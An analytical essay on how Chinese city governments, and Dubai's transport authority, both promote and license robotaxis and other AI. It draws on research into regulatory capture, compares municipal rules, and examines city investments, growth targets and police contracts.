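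Factories just upstream of a monitoring station emitted 57% less pollution than those just downstream and were 24% less productive, mainly because they had to buy more equipment to clean up their waste, according to *Productivity in Polluting Industries*, the University of Chicago's summary of the research. The productivity gap did not exist before 2003 and extended only a few kilometres upstream. He and colleagues conclude that officials were strict where the station could detect pollution and neglected the polluters downstream.

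Some officials managed the readings quite openly. He, Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Environmental Regulation and Firm-Level Productivity*, reproduce an internal order from December 2017 in which a city government told listed polluting firms to shut down temporarily, for a period that depended on the readings at three stations. They also estimate the cost of a large cut in water pollution at more than 200 billion yuan of lost output, and say that judging whether the rules are too strict requires knowing how much people value clean water.

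The comparison of factories upstream and downstream of the stations measures how unevenly officials enforced the rules, so it can't show how much cleaner the rivers became overall. Some production may have moved downstream. But it is the most convincing of these studies on cause and effect, because factories just upstream and just downstream of a station differ in few other respects. Officials were careful only about what the stations measured, even though the measurements were accurate.

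### From mines to robotaxis

The Chinese studies' findings about officials are the most applicable to robotaxis. The inspectors in those studies worked for local leaders who wanted growth, as do the departments that license robotaxis. The companies supplied much of the information about their own accidents, as robotaxi companies do under Shanghai's rules. A city that set its transport department a ceiling for robotaxi accidents could expect the same bunching below the limit. If the city judged the department on the accident rate within a demonstration zone, the department might supervise carefully inside the zone and less on the roads around it.

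The statistics carry over much less well to robotaxis, which cause too few deaths. The state mines in the coal study had about 30 deaths per province in an average year, enough for a doubling to stand out. Suppose two cities have fleets of the same size, and robotaxis cause an average of one death a year in the first and two in the second, where supervision is worse. In about four years out of ten, luck alone would give the second city no more deaths than the first. A researcher would need some twenty years of records to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and by then both cities would have replaced their cars many times.

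Less serious incidents, such as minor collisions and cars that block a road, are common enough to count, but the recorded number depends heavily on reporting rules. In 2008 China tightened the rules on disclosing workplace deaths, and the share of listed companies in Fisman and Wang's sample that reported at least one death rose eightfold in a single year, though there was no evidence that work had become eight times as dangerous. A city that starts to require full reports of robotaxi faults will look worse than a city that doesn't, even if it supervises robotaxis better.

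Serious robotaxi accidents should be easier for researchers to count than mining deaths. The gap between connected and unconnected companies was smallest in coal mining, and Fisman and Wang think this may be because remote mines can hide deaths more easily. A robotaxi crashes on a public street in front of witnesses, so its operator would struggle to hide a serious accident. The operator could hide the cause more easily, since the evidence is in its own software and driving logs.

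No comparable study of AI oversight seems to exist yet. The most practical model is probably Konisky and Teodoro's work on American public utilities, because they counted breaches and penalties, which are far more frequent than deaths. For robotaxis, the nearest equivalents are traffic offences, late incident reports and fines, which researchers could use to compare companies that a city part-owns with the rest. Traffic offences would be the best place to start, because police and road cameras can record them without the company's help. But the police often sit on the panel that approves the tests, so even this count would not be fully independent.

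## City rules that both promote and license self-driving cars

In a Chinese city, several departments usually decide together whether a self-driving car may use public roads. Their officials meet in a joint working group, which includes the traffic police and the department that wants the industry to grow. The city's rules determine which department leads the group, who watches the cars and who can stop them. Beijing has rewritten its rules several times since 2017, which shows how these arrangements can change.

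### Beijing's joint working group

Under Beijing's *Detailed Rules for Managing Road Tests of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020), a group of three departments decided on applications. The transport commission led the group, and the other members were the traffic police and the economy and informatisation bureau, which promotes industry. The group met regularly, recorded its decisions in its minutes, and chose a committee of experts in transport, cars, computing, law and other fields.

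Companies applied to an authorised third party, an outside organisation that handled most of the process. It checked the papers within ten working days, inspected the car, connected it to a monitoring platform and convened a panel from the expert committee. Within five working days of the panel's meeting, the joint group met and made a decision based on the experts' opinion. An approved company then took the decision to the police, who issued temporary number plates.

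The third party continued to supervise the cars on the road. It collected their data, made spot checks, and could order a company to change or end a test. After an accident, it could suspend the car. The company had to send the third party the driving data within 24 hours, a report within ten days, and an analysis of the causes after the police determined fault. Only the joint group could allow a suspended car back on the road, so Beijing's rules were clearer about restarts than Shanghai's.

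This arrangement gave one organisation a great deal of control over what officials knew, and a chance to help a company by withholding information. The rules included one safeguard, which required companies to keep recorded driving data for at least three years and let the joint group inspect it at any time. The police could therefore check the third party's account if they had the time and the specialists.

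The rules did not name the third party that supervised the tests or set any conditions on its shareholders, so a company with test plates could also have owned part of the organisation supervising it. This was a practical concern because one applicant was dominant. Baidu had 45 of the 56 cars that received plates in 2018, according to the Beijing economy bureau's *2018 Report on Road Tests of Self-Driving Vehicles*.

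One candidate for the third party is the Beijing Innovation Center for Mobility Intelligent. In March 2020 it published figures on all the companies testing in the city, as Monika (2020) reported in *Baidu tops Beijing's autonomous driving road test applicants by testing range*. Compiling these figures would require broad access, but that doesn't prove the centre was the third party. It is also unclear whether any licensed company had a stake in the third party.

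The 2020 rules also made it much easier to carry passengers. Under the 2019 version, a company's cars had to drive 100,000 kilometres in self-driving mode before they could carry the company's staff as test passengers, 500,000 before they could carry the public, and a million before they could do so without a test engineer on board. The 2020 version cut these distances to 20,000, 50,000 and 100,000 kilometres, and required companies to report on their tests every three months instead of every month.

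This relaxation may have been a concession to the industry, but the old distances were hardly realistic. By Monika's figures, the 13 companies testing in Beijing in 2018 and 2019 drove 1.04 million kilometres between them, about as far as the old rules would have required one company to drive. The joint group also tightened some rules in 2020. Cars had to send nine kinds of data to the monitoring platform in real time instead of four, and the minimum accident cover for a test passenger rose from 1 million to 2 million yuan. A transport department led the group throughout, with the police as members, so the relaxation can't be blamed on the industry bureau alone.

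### The industry bureau moves to the front

In 2021 Beijing set up a "policy pilot zone" for self-driving cars, covering a 225-square-kilometre new town, an airport and about 143 kilometres of fast roads. The city's plan gave the lead to the economy bureau and the committee that manages the Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area, an industrial district. The committee ran the zone and could write its own test rules "according to industry development trends", review applications, decide how many cars to allow, and deal with violations. The traffic police and the transport commission became cooperating departments.

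The eight-page plan combined all three roles. The committee would grow the industry and license its tests, and the zone would install connected-car equipment, starting with official cars, buses and street sweepers. The plan also called for an "error-tolerance" system that would define which mistakes to forgive, to encourage companies to innovate and officials to act boldly.

The zone issued most of the new rules over the next two years. In a reply to a proposal from a city legislator, the economy bureau listed the zone's rules on self-driving buses, driverless cars, paid services and shuttles. It credited the older joint group with one set of rules, issued in January 2023 for delivery vehicles. The bureau described the self-driving industry as a speciality of Beijing's manufacturing and the zone's policies as a way to "seize" an opportunity.

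The *Beijing Regulations on Autonomous Vehicles*, in force since April 2025, extended much of this to the whole city. The economy bureau is now responsible for both promoting the industry and managing road tests and demonstrations. It receives applications, organises the review, confirms the result and chooses the roads for each test. The transport commission handles the later stage, when companies run pilot services. The police issue plates and deal with offences and accidents.

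The regulations require the departments to form a coordination body with carmakers and operators, and officials who write policy on self-driving cars must listen fully to companies and professional bodies. The regulations do not require officials to listen to residents. They do commit the government to supporting media and industry groups in "guiding public opinion" to create a tolerant social environment for the cars.

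City legislators also changed several things between the consultation draft of 2024 and the final text. Some of the changes made oversight stronger:

- Under the draft, departments could have delegated reviews, suspensions and terminations to outside organisations. The final version has no such clause.
- The draft allowed a "regulatory sandbox", a space with lighter rules for new products. The legislators removed it.
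- They added fines, of which the draft had none, and made the transport commission and police partners in the annual evaluation of the industry.

Other changes went the opposite way. The final text dropped the draft's requirements that officials consider public opinion when choosing roads for the cars and that the annual public report cover shortcomings as well as good practice. It also replaced a planned safety monitoring platform, meant to help the police investigate accidents and their causes, with a "service management platform" to which companies must upload their driving data.

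The fines are small. A company that runs a pilot service without permission loses its illegal income and may have to pay between 30,000 and 100,000 yuan. One that refuses to provide proper safety staff pays at most 30,000 yuan. In Shenzhen, a company that tests without permission pays between 100,000 and 500,000 yuan, and the police seize its cars.

### Six sets of rules compared

Other cities have divided the work differently. The table below compares the two Beijing texts with Shanghai's 2021 measures, Hangzhou's *Regulations on Promoting the Testing and Application of Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (2024), Shenzhen's regulation as revised in 2026, and the 2026 draft rules of Xiamen's industry bureau. It omits company fraud and bribery, which several cities punish.

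| Rules | Stated purpose | Who approves | Who can suspend or end activities | Must anyone publish incidents? | Conflict-of-interest clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 2020 | Develop and apply the technology, raise innovation, regulate tests | Joint group led by the transport commission | Third party can halt tests; joint group withdraws approval | No, but the group must announce withdrawn approvals | None |
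| Shanghai, 2021 | Industry growth, orderly testing, road safety, legal rights | Economy commission, transport department or both, depending on the stage | Economy, transport and police departments | No, only regular reports on testing in general | Third party must be independent and impartial; nothing on departments |
| Hangzhou, 2024 | Regulate and promote testing, road safety, innovation, industry growth | Economy bureau, with other members of the joint mechanism | Economy bureau | No | None |
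| Beijing, 2025 | Regulate and promote use, smart transport, public interest, life and property | Economy bureau for tests; transport commission for pilot services | Transport commission can end a pilot after grave maintenance failures; no general clause | No, only an annual report on the industry | None |
| Shenzhen, 2026 | Regulate use, personal safety, property, road safety, industry growth | Departments in a joint mechanism led by the transport bureau; industry bureau for car models | National test rules apply; industry bureau can restrict approved models | No | None |
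| Xiamen, 2026 draft | Smart transport, faster use of the technology, industry growth, regulate tests | Joint mechanism, with the industry bureau leading daily work | Joint mechanism, where it finds a major safety risk | No | None |

Beijing's 2020 rules and Xiamen's draft don't list safety among their purposes. The omission has a limited effect because inspectors apply the detailed conditions, and some of Xiamen's are quite strict. Under the draft, a company that fails to report a serious accident within 24 hours could lose its permission to operate for 24 months. But the stated purposes can influence officials in doubtful cases. Xiamen's joint mechanism would have an explicit duty to advance the industry, and it would also decide whether a test had become too dangerous to continue.

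Shenzhen's regulation has the most cautious wording. Its principles include "strict supervision", while Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou use versions of "inclusive and prudent". The Shenzhen justice bureau's English translation of the original 2022 text puts personal safety and property before the growth of the industry, and the 2026 revision did not change that clause. Shenzhen has put its transport bureau in charge of testing, though its industry bureau, which promotes the industry, keeps the important power to decide which car models may go on sale. Shenzhen has a large technology industry too, so Beijing and Hangzhou can't easily argue that a city needs its industry bureau to run the tests.

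However, the revision gave Shenzhen's government more freedom to expand by letting it open the whole city to tests and demonstrations and try out commercial services. Shanghai's measures also favour expansion. They require officials to gradually widen the area open to the cars, but not to review whether an area should shrink.

The *Regulations on Promoting the Development of Intelligent Connected Vehicles in Wuhan* took effect on 1 March 2025, a year before Baidu's cars stopped in the city's streets. Amara reports in *China's Wuhan city issues regulations to promote intelligent connected vehicle development* that the measures support development and innovation, build infrastructure and promote the technology's use. The city already saw its licensing rules as a way to compete. In April 2024 the *Hubei Daily*, the province's official newspaper, reported that Wuhan had issued China's first policy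 on driverless commercial trials to take the lead in a new field.

Several cities also write their own services into the rules. Shanghai gives priority to buses, road maintenance, short shuttle routes and deliveries. Beijing supports self-driving buses, street sweepers and security patrols. The departments that approve these vehicles may therefore be approving the city's own suppliers.

### Accidents that stay inside the system

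Companies have to report accidents to officials, often in detail, but none of the six texts requires anyone to make individual accidents or their causes public.

In Hangzhou, for example, a company that charges the public for rides must announce its fares seven days in advance. If one of its cars has an accident, the company must send the data to the police within 24 hours, analyse the accident under the guidance of the district police, and report to them and to the economy bureau. Passengers have no right to read the analysis.

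In Shenzhen, companies can obtain anonymised data on offences and accidents that involve their own products, if the police agree. The regulation gives researchers and residents no similar access. It also requires cars to keep data on a fault for only 30 days, compared with at least a year in Shanghai. An owner must preserve the record of an accident, but a fault that only blocks a road may not count as an accident, so the data could be gone if investigators were slow to ask for it.

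General reports don't necessarily cover accidents. Shanghai's economy commission has to publish regular information on testing, and a city working group's *Report on the Development of Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (2025) covers 2024. The group's full name includes the word "promotion", and the report's foreword is about building up the industry. The report has nine sections, including one on data security, but no section heading refers to accidents or road safety. Beijing's annual report must cover roads, travel habits, the car industry and scientific progress. Officials may add other matters, including accidents, if they think it necessary.

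Beijing's older rules were better in this respect. The joint group had to announce any approval it withdrew and publish a list of companies that had broken the rules. It also had to withdraw approval if the media or the public exposed an offence and the police confirmed it, which gave outsiders a way to start an investigation. The 2025 regulations have no such clause, though the detailed rules that departments write under them could restore it.

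### Who checks the checkers

No city in the table requires a department to declare a stake in a company it licenses, or an official to withdraw from a decision because of one. A city's self-driving rules don't need to cover officials' personal conflicts, because other Chinese laws on civil servants already do. But those laws are about an official's own relatives and money, and the six texts don't address a department's interest in its own growth plan.

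Shanghai comes closest to dealing with conflicts of interest. The organisations that assess cars for the city must work independently, objectively and impartially, and take responsibility for their reports. The principle is sound, but the measures include no test of independence, such as a limit on shareholdings or a duty to disclose clients. Companies' experts may also sit on the panel that advises the city on safety and ethics.

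In Xiamen, the problem would be overlapping jobs. The city's product quality inspection institute would test the cars' driving functions, alongside provincial testing centres. It would also house the secretariat of the expert committee that evaluates applications, do the first check of application papers and track the cars on the road. An institute that had passed a car on the test track would be slow to report that its own test had missed something. However, a public institute is unlikely to have a carmaker as a shareholder, and having the same engineers follow a car from the track to the road has practical advantages.

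Hangzhou's rules protect a department and its staff from a negative evaluation if they make a mistake in supervising self-driving cars, as long as they broke no binding rule, followed the proper procedure, worked diligently without seeking private gain, and acted to repair or prevent the harm. By contrast, the "no safety, no promotion" rules in Chinese provinces made officials' promotion depend on safety.

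Hangzhou's approach is defensible because officials who expect punishment for any accident may refuse every application or hide problems, as some provincial officials seem to have done with workplace deaths. The clause also protects officials who suspend a service and turn out to be wrong. But Hangzhou's economy bureau also has to fulfil a growth plan, and an over-cautious official would still have to explain the missing growth. For such an official, the clause reduces the risk of approving a car more than the risk of refusing one.

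### One authority for everything in Dubai

Dubai's Roads and Transport Authority promotes, uses and licenses AI. It agreed on a plan with Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, for the size of a robotaxi fleet, and it also issued Apollo Go's test permit. An inspector who wanted to refuse the permit would have had to disrupt a plan their own employer had signed.

The emirate's 2030 target for driverless trips adds to the pressure, because the Authority needs to license vehicles to meet it. Some of the trips can come from the metro, whose trains already run without drivers, so the target doesn't translate directly into a number of robotaxis. Guangzhou's industry bureau proposed a more direct target in its draft plan for the car industry, which aims for 10,000 self-driving vehicles in commercial operation by 2027, with the whole city open to them. Meeting that target would require thousands of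 permits.

Dubai's arrangement has some advantages. When a robotaxi blocks a road there, it is clear which organisation is responsible, whereas in a Chinese city the industry, transport and police departments can blame one another. The Authority also knows the roads and the passengers from running its own services. And because Baidu is a foreign supplier, refusing it a licence would put fewer local jobs at risk than in a city that hosts the developer. A licensor that can turn to another supplier is also in a stronger position than one that has built its industrial plan around a single company. These advantages make it easier for Dubai to refuse a licence, but someone inside the Authority still has to propose the refusal.

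### Can the police say no?

Defenders of the Chinese system could reply that a joint group prevents this problem. The traffic police have no growth target for robotaxis, and they have to deal with crashes and stuck cars. If they sit on the panel and issue the plates, they can speak for road safety and perhaps block a bad application. The texts support part of this argument.

The rules that name the panel's members include the police. The police also determine who was at fault in an accident, so the industry bureau can't decide on its own that someone else caused a crash. Under Beijing's rules on test roads, local traffic police help review each road that a district proposes.

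But the district, or the development area's committee, plans the roads, assesses the risk, organises that review and then files the papers with the joint group. The police are therefore commenting on a proposal from a body that may be competing to attract the companies. Chongqing's 2022 rules made the governments of pilot districts, or their development-area committees, full members of the joint group alongside the economy, transport, urban management and police departments. The city's 2026 rules on motorway tests then gave the group the job of both managing the tests and advancing the industry, so police who attend its meetings are taking part in promotion too.

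None of the texts in the table has a rule for settling disagreements among members, such as a vote, a unanimity requirement or a police veto over approvals. An objection from the police may be enough to stop an application if the departments decide by consensus, but it may have no effect if the chair decides after hearing everyone. Beijing's 2020 rules required minutes but did not require the group to publish them, so an outsider could not tell how the group had decided.

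No self-driving car may legally use the roads without number plates, which could give the police a veto, but the rules treat the plates mostly as the last step in the paperwork. Under Xiamen's draft rules, a company would apply to the police with its confirmed safety declaration and the usual vehicle documents. The draft would not require the police to reassess the driving system, and it gives them no grounds to refuse a company whose papers are in order. In Hangzhou, delivery robots and other small driverless vehicles don't need police plates. The economy bureau, which also promotes the industry, issues their identification tags, so it controls every step before they reach the street.

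Shenzhen gives its traffic police the clearest independent power. Driverless cars may travel only in areas and on roads that the police have designated. The police can leave a road off the list without the industry bureau's consent, and anyone can see which roads are missing by comparing the list with a map. The city government could still put pressure on the police, particularly if it decided to open the whole city. But the police would have to designate the roads themselves and would share the blame for any harm that followed, which gives them a reason to resist.

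The police also need to know enough to object. After a crash, they usually ask who broke the traffic rules, which they can often answer from video and witnesses. Engineers have to work out whether the same software fault exists in 500 other cars, and the company does the first analysis. In Hangzhou the district police guide that analysis, though they may have little experience of driving software. Beijing's 2020 rules gave the joint group a right to the raw data, which is more useful to an officer who doubts the company's analysis than attending a meeting.

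Dealing with several departments does seem to burden companies. *A Big Leap in Chinese Autonomous Driving Has Arrived, With Caveats* (Lu, 2026) reports that Sun Yin, the chairman of Eastern Hongqiao Group, asked for "one-stop services for approvals and oversight" at Shanghai's annual political meetings in February 2026, so that companies would not have to go through multiple steps. Sun also wanted a platform to monitor the cars in real time and flag safety risks, so Sun was not asking for less supervision. But some of those steps allow a department other than the promoter to refuse. A one-stop service could spare companies from sending the same papers to three offices and still let each office make its own decision. If it merged the decisions as well, the police would lose the influence that the joint group is supposed to give them.

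## City money in AI: parks, investment funds and police contracts

When a transport department refuses a permit or suspends a service, its city may lose money, jobs or progress towards a target. How much the city could lose depends partly on what it has put into the industry, and Wuhan's published figures allow a rough estimate.

### What Wuhan has put in

Wuhan's January 2023 agreement with Baidu is the closest link between the city's industrial policy and its robotaxis, but in Gabriella's account neither side promised any money. Wuhan agreed to support Baidu and its affiliates in running driverless services on a large commercial scale, as long as they followed the regulations, and the two sides agreed to build a world-class zone for such services. The requirement to follow regulations left the city's departments free to refuse Baidu a permit, but, as in Dubai, a refusal would have disrupted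 an agreement their own government had signed.

In April 2025, Baidu held a conference for software developers in the Wuhan Economic and Technological Development Zone, the industrial district where its driverless car service had started in May 2022. *Baidu AI Developer Conference opens in WEDZ* (China Daily, 2025), an article from the zone's own website, reports that more than 5,000 people came and presents driverless vehicles as one of the zone's successes.

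The zone also invests in the wider car industry. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that on 3 February 2026 the zone's investment company agreed with two firms from the Liantou group to set up a 1 billion yuan fund for digital technology in cars. A Gasgoo headline described the partners as "state capital". The zone already had two other funds for technology and start-ups. The report on the new fund doesn't give each partner's share of the money or name the companies they will invest in, so the fund may never own part of a robotaxi operator.

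On 25 August 2026 the Wuhan Economic & Technological Development Zone began building a western extension of its park for connected and electric vehicles. Gasgoo's *Wuhan ETDZ Intelligent Connected and Electric Vehicle Industrial Park (West Zone)* (2026) reports that the first phase will cost about 1.5 billion yuan and that the first tenants are expected in June 2027. The zone had already announced other projects, including one covered in China Daily's *New industrial park breaks ground in Wuhan* (2023) and several deals covered in Gasgoo's *Wuhan Economic & Technological Development Zone Secures Multiple Key Projects Again*.

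| Date | Project | Amount in yuan | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Technology park with 330,000 square metres of buildings | 1.39 billion | China Daily |
| Early 2026 | 11 projects in vehicles, car parts, new materials and manufacturing | 10 billion | Gasgoo |
| February 2026 | Fund for digital technology in cars | 1 billion | Internet Info Agency |
| August 2026 | Western extension of the vehicle park, first phase | About 1.5 billion | Gasgoo |

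These sums come to nearly 14 billion yuan, but the total overstates what the city has at risk. Much of it is probably the companies' own investment. Most of the factories would survive a ban on robotaxis, because the western extension is meant for makers of cockpit materials, trim, wiring and chassis parts, who can sell to any carmaker. Wuhan would likely lose only a small fraction of the 14 billion if its transport bureau said no to Baidu, and that potential loss is the figure that matters for oversight.

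The two interests do overlap in some places. The state-owned carmaker Dongfeng, Wuhan's other licensed operator in 2023, signed a deal with the new park through its industry collaboration office. According to the Hubei provincial government's press office, the park already houses more than 30 leading firms, including the carmaker Geely and Xpeng's parts business, with combined revenue of over 100 billion yuan. An official who worried about the district's image as a home for intelligent cars could therefore hesitate to suspend robotaxis, even if the suspension itself cost little.

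The extension is in the neighbouring city of Hanchuan, where land costs about 180,000 yuan per mu (a fifteenth of a hectare), far less than in Wuhan. At that price the first 365 mu would cost about 66 million yuan, under 5% of the first phase's budget. Wuhan will keep the research and Hanchuan will get the factories, and the partners have set up a joint company to plan the site, find tenants and support them. Hanchuan now has a reason to want Wuhan's car industry to do well, though its departments have no say in Wuhan's permits.

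### Targets for growth

Officials are also responsible for meeting growth targets. Wuhan's AI plan for 2025, published in full by the Chinese technology news site ijiwei, called for the city's AI industry to grow by 30% and for 20 large AI models for particular industries. The Wuhan government's digital economy plan for 2025–2027 has a lower target, average growth of 10% a year in the value added by core digital industries. Hubei, the province that includes Wuhan, aims for an AI industry of 350 billion yuan by 2027, according to Taibo's *Hubei Province releases Implementation Opinions on Accelerating the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

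Such targets should put more pressure to keep robotaxis running on the district that hosts them than on the city as a whole. The development zone's core AI output passed 10 billion yuan in 2024, which was 20% of the city's total of about 50 billion. To grow by 30%, the city needed another 15 billion yuan, and the zone needed another 3 billion if it had to match that rate. Suppose that suspending a robotaxi service for a year would remove 300 million yuan of output. That would be 2% of the growth the city needed and 10% of the growth the zone needed. The added pressure on the district is a problem where its own committee reviews applications, as in Beijing's pilot zone.

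The statistics behind these targets are not very reliable. According to China Daily, Optics Valley, Wuhan's other big technology district, had an AI industry worth over 60 billion yuan in 2025, more than 60% of the city's total. That implies a city total of up to 100 billion, about double the previous year's figure. The two districts probably counted different things, since "core AI output" and "AI industry" can cover very different sets of companies, though Wuhan may instead have beaten its 30% target by a wide margin. Beijing's numbers are just as hard to reconcile. The Beijing government's *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan* gives the target for 2026, while Xinhua's *Beijing targets trillion-yuan AI industry within two years* (2026) reports a plan for the core industry to pass 1 trillion. If both counted the same companies, the industry would have to grow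 by more than 80% in the year after 2026.

Vague targets may do less harm to oversight than precise ones, because an official who can change what counts towards a target has less need to worry about one suspended fleet. Shanghai has precise targets for self-driving vehicles. Its action plan of January 2026 calls for Level 4 vehicles to make more than 6 million passenger trips and carry 800,000 standard containers by 2027, on over 5,000 kilometres of open roads. If the passenger trips were spread evenly over 2026 and 2027, halting all services for a month would mean about 250,000 fewer trips, or 4% of the target. Officials would notice that shortfall, though they could make it up later.

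Shanghai's industry, transport and police departments issued this plan together, so the police there, like those in Chongqing, now have a part in promotion. The police may have signed only because the plan involves roads, and their superiors may not judge them on the number of trips.

Nanjing officials have treated test permits as a tool of industrial policy. The city's three-year plan for connected vehicles reports that the industry, police and transport departments jointly promoted road tests and gave 15 test licences to Baidu and others, whose cars drove over 350,000 kilometres. According to the plan, the tests helped bring more than 40 new products and technologies from local firms and laboratories into trial use. On this view, refusing Baidu a test licence would also have held back the Nanjing companies that supplied the roadside equipment. The plan's section on test results gives hours,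 kilometres and products, but no count of accidents.

### Baidu's other partners

Guangzhou's Huangpu district has a different kind of stake from Wuhan's, because the district gets a working transport system from Baidu. South Korea's smart-city portal describes a project with four groups of vehicles (self-driving taxis, buses, patrol cars and work vehicles), a control platform, vehicle management systems and a support centre for traffic management. The portal gives no price, so the size of the stake is unknown, but it could still influence a regulator. If the city found the taxis unsafe and withdrew their permits, the district would lose one of the four vehicle groups in a system it had helped to set up. If the fault lay in software that all four groups shared, it could lose its buses and patrol cars too.

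Baidu can also turn to other governments. On 2 March 2026, four weeks before its cars stopped in Wuhan, it signed an agreement with the island province of Hainan, Internet Info Agency reported. The two sides will set up a joint task force and begin building an international regional centre for Apollo Go. The agreement adds to the rivalry between cities, which can reward lenient rules, although moving Baidu's fleet and staff out of Wuhan would be expensive.

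Hong Kong, which has its own laws and its own transport regulator, is a partial comparison. *Hong Kong ramps up autonomous vehicle tests as Baidu expands trials* (Lam, 2026) reports that the government had issued seven pilot licences covering 63 self-driving vehicles by June 2026, and that Baidu was testing its cars there. These figures show that the government licenses the companies, but not whether it owns shares in them or buys their products. Dubai comes closer to combining the roles. Its fleet plan with Apollo Go doesn't require its transport authority to own any part of Baidu, though a city can be heavily committed to a company without owning shares in it.

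### How police contracts help companies grow

Police departments buy facial recognition to find suspects and watch crowds. Besides payment, the companies that sell it may get footage they can't buy elsewhere, showing very large numbers of faces from many angles. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, asked whether this footage helps the companies make products for private customers, such as systems for shops.

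The answer isn't obvious, because a police contract can also hold a company back. In their model, a company's output of commercial software, q_c, is

q_c = F(d_g, d_p, s, n_c; X, C)

Here d_g is the government data that comes with the contract, d_p is the company's private data, and s covers other things that help with every product, such as software for handling large datasets. n_c is the staff and equipment devoted to commercial products, while X and C stand for other features of the company and the contract, including political connections. Software for the government has a similar equation with its own staff, n_g. The government data enters both equations because an algorithm trained on police footage can also work in a shop. But a demanding police contract may take staff away from commercial work, so the total effect of more government data could be positive, zero or negative.

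To measure it, Beraja and colleagues matched data on nearly all of China's facial recognition companies to a database of government contracts. They counted each company's software from official product registrations and used a neural network to classify it as commercial or government. They labeled a police contract "data-rich" if, when the police awarded it, government units in the same prefecture had already bought more than the median number of high-resolution cameras, and "data-scarce" if they had bought fewer.

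Over three years, companies with data-rich contracts increased their commercial product releases by about two more than companies with data-scarce contracts did. Their output of government software rose too, so the police work did not crowd out the commercial work.

The comparison is convincing because both groups had won police contracts, so anything that every such contract brings, such as income or prestige, cancels out. The two groups had also developed at a similar pace before the contracts. Beraja and colleagues ruled out several other explanations, namely that data-rich contracts brought more capital, different tasks, a better reputation, easier access to customers or closer links with local government. They could not directly control for hidden changes in a company around the time it won a contract. Their camera count measures how much footage the police could collect, which may differ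 from how much the police shared. A minor program also counts as much as a major one. The economist Matilde Bombardini, in *Discussion of Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021)*, still credited this work and its companion study as the first to show that government purchases of AI affect commercial development in this way.

Two extra products in three years is a modest gain for one company. But a city that buys a security system also helps its supplier develop, even if the police haven't considered this. That gives the city a reason to keep the supplier even if the system works badly, because the company would lose a source of data as well as income if the contract were cancelled. The finding that political connections don't explain the growth reflects well on the cities, since it suggests that the companies gained from the data and not from official favour. It doesn't show how strictly the police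 judged the products they had bought.

Suppliers of security equipment can be large local employers. In the *Hubei Daily*, Huang, Li and Yan quote the chairman of the parent group of Hikvision, which makes surveillance cameras, as saying that the company has nearly 5,000 staff in Wuhan and had revenue of over 7 billion yuan there in 2025. Its research base cost about 2.1 billion yuan and its factory 2.6 billion, and over 21 years it has worked with more than 2,000 local suppliers. These are the company's own figures, and they don't include how much Wuhan's police buy from it. Hikvision's own investment in Wuhan is several times the size of the development zone's new fund, so a city can become dependent on a company without investing in it.

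In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether facial recognition and authoritarian rule support each other. They examined 9,267 instances of unrest in China from 2014 to 2020 and nearly 3 million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog. Local police bought more facial recognition after unrest in their area, and places that had bought more of it later had less unrest. The companies that won the contracts went on to innovate more, for both private customers and the state.

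The counts of unrest come from GDELT, a database that draws on news reports, so they miss protests that no one reported. If the police also became better at keeping protests out of the news, some of the fall in unrest could be a fall in coverage. The link between unrest and AI purchases seems firmer, and Beraja told IEEE Spectrum, in *China's AI-Tocracy Quells Protests and Boosts AI Innovation*, that it was strong. A city may choose a system because it wants order quickly, and then find that it is also supporting a growing company. Neither the wish for order nor an interest in the company's success gives officials much reason to publish the system's mistakes.

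### Funds that invest first

Many Chinese cities also buy shares in young AI companies through government venture capital funds. Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, compared these funds with private ones. The government funds were more spread out across the country. They chose AI companies that looked weaker at the time but later grew faster than those the private funds chose. Private investors often invested in a company after a government fund had done so, especially when the company looked weak and a fund from its home town had invested in it directly.

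Beraja and colleagues explain part of the results by suggesting that a home-town fund may know things about a local company that a distant investor doesn't, so private investors treat the government's investment as a recommendation. *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a brief from Stanford University's centre on China's economy, reports that among AI firms with both kinds of funding, 71% got the government money first. That figure leaves out companies that private investors never joined, so it can't show how often a government's recommendation attracts them. The faster growth is also hard to interpret, because the companies that government funds chose had produced less software to begin with. A firm that goes from one product to three has tripled its output, while one that goes from 20 to 30 has grown by only half. The brief adds that it is unclear whether the gains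 in innovation justify the size of the investments.

This order of events could matter for oversight even where the city's shareholding is small. If a city fund invested 10 million yuan in a local robotaxi company and drew in 90 million from private investors, it would have only its own 10 million at risk if regulators found a serious fault. But its recommendation would look bad, and the next private investor might ignore it. A city known for judging companies well therefore has more to lose than the money it invested. That reputation could also help oversight if the fund made safety checks part of its decision to invest and shared what it found.

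Several governments can own parts of the same company. In June 2026 Lightwheel, which makes data and evaluation tools for robots and other physical AI, raised 1 billion yuan from investors including government-backed funds from Beijing's Zhongguancun district, Sichuan and Shandong, according to Gasgoo's *Lightwheel Secures Another 1 Billion Yuan in Strategic Financing* (2026). Shared ownership leaves each government with less to lose. But evaluation tools like Lightwheel's may one day help officials judge whether a machine is safe, and a government that had invested in Lightwheel and used its tools would be relying on a company it partly owned.

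Wuhan is likely to hold more of these stakes. On the day the development zone signed its new fund, the city held a conference on its digital economy and discussed an action plan for 2026 to 2028. China Daily's *Wuhan aims to become leading city in digital intelligent economy* (2026) reports that the government will take the lead in opening research, industry, public services and city administration to AI, and will strengthen its financial support for the companies. The city could then be both a company's first investor and its first customer.

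### From stakes to safety decisions

These records can show how large a city's stake is, when the city acquired it and which company benefits, but not whether the stake changed a decision about safety. The studies by Beraja and colleagues count software, contracts, unrest and investments, and those counts don't include a department's refusal of a dangerous application. A large stake might also have little effect, as government shareholdings seemed to in Fisman and Wang's study of workplace deaths.

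Researchers could use company registers to choose which decisions to examine, by matching the shareholders of every company that has applied for a self-driving permit against the funds the city controls. They would have to follow chains of ownership, since a city may put money into one fund that buys part of another. They would also need to include companies the city supports in other ways, because a search for shareholdings alone would miss an agreement like the one between Wuhan and Baidu.

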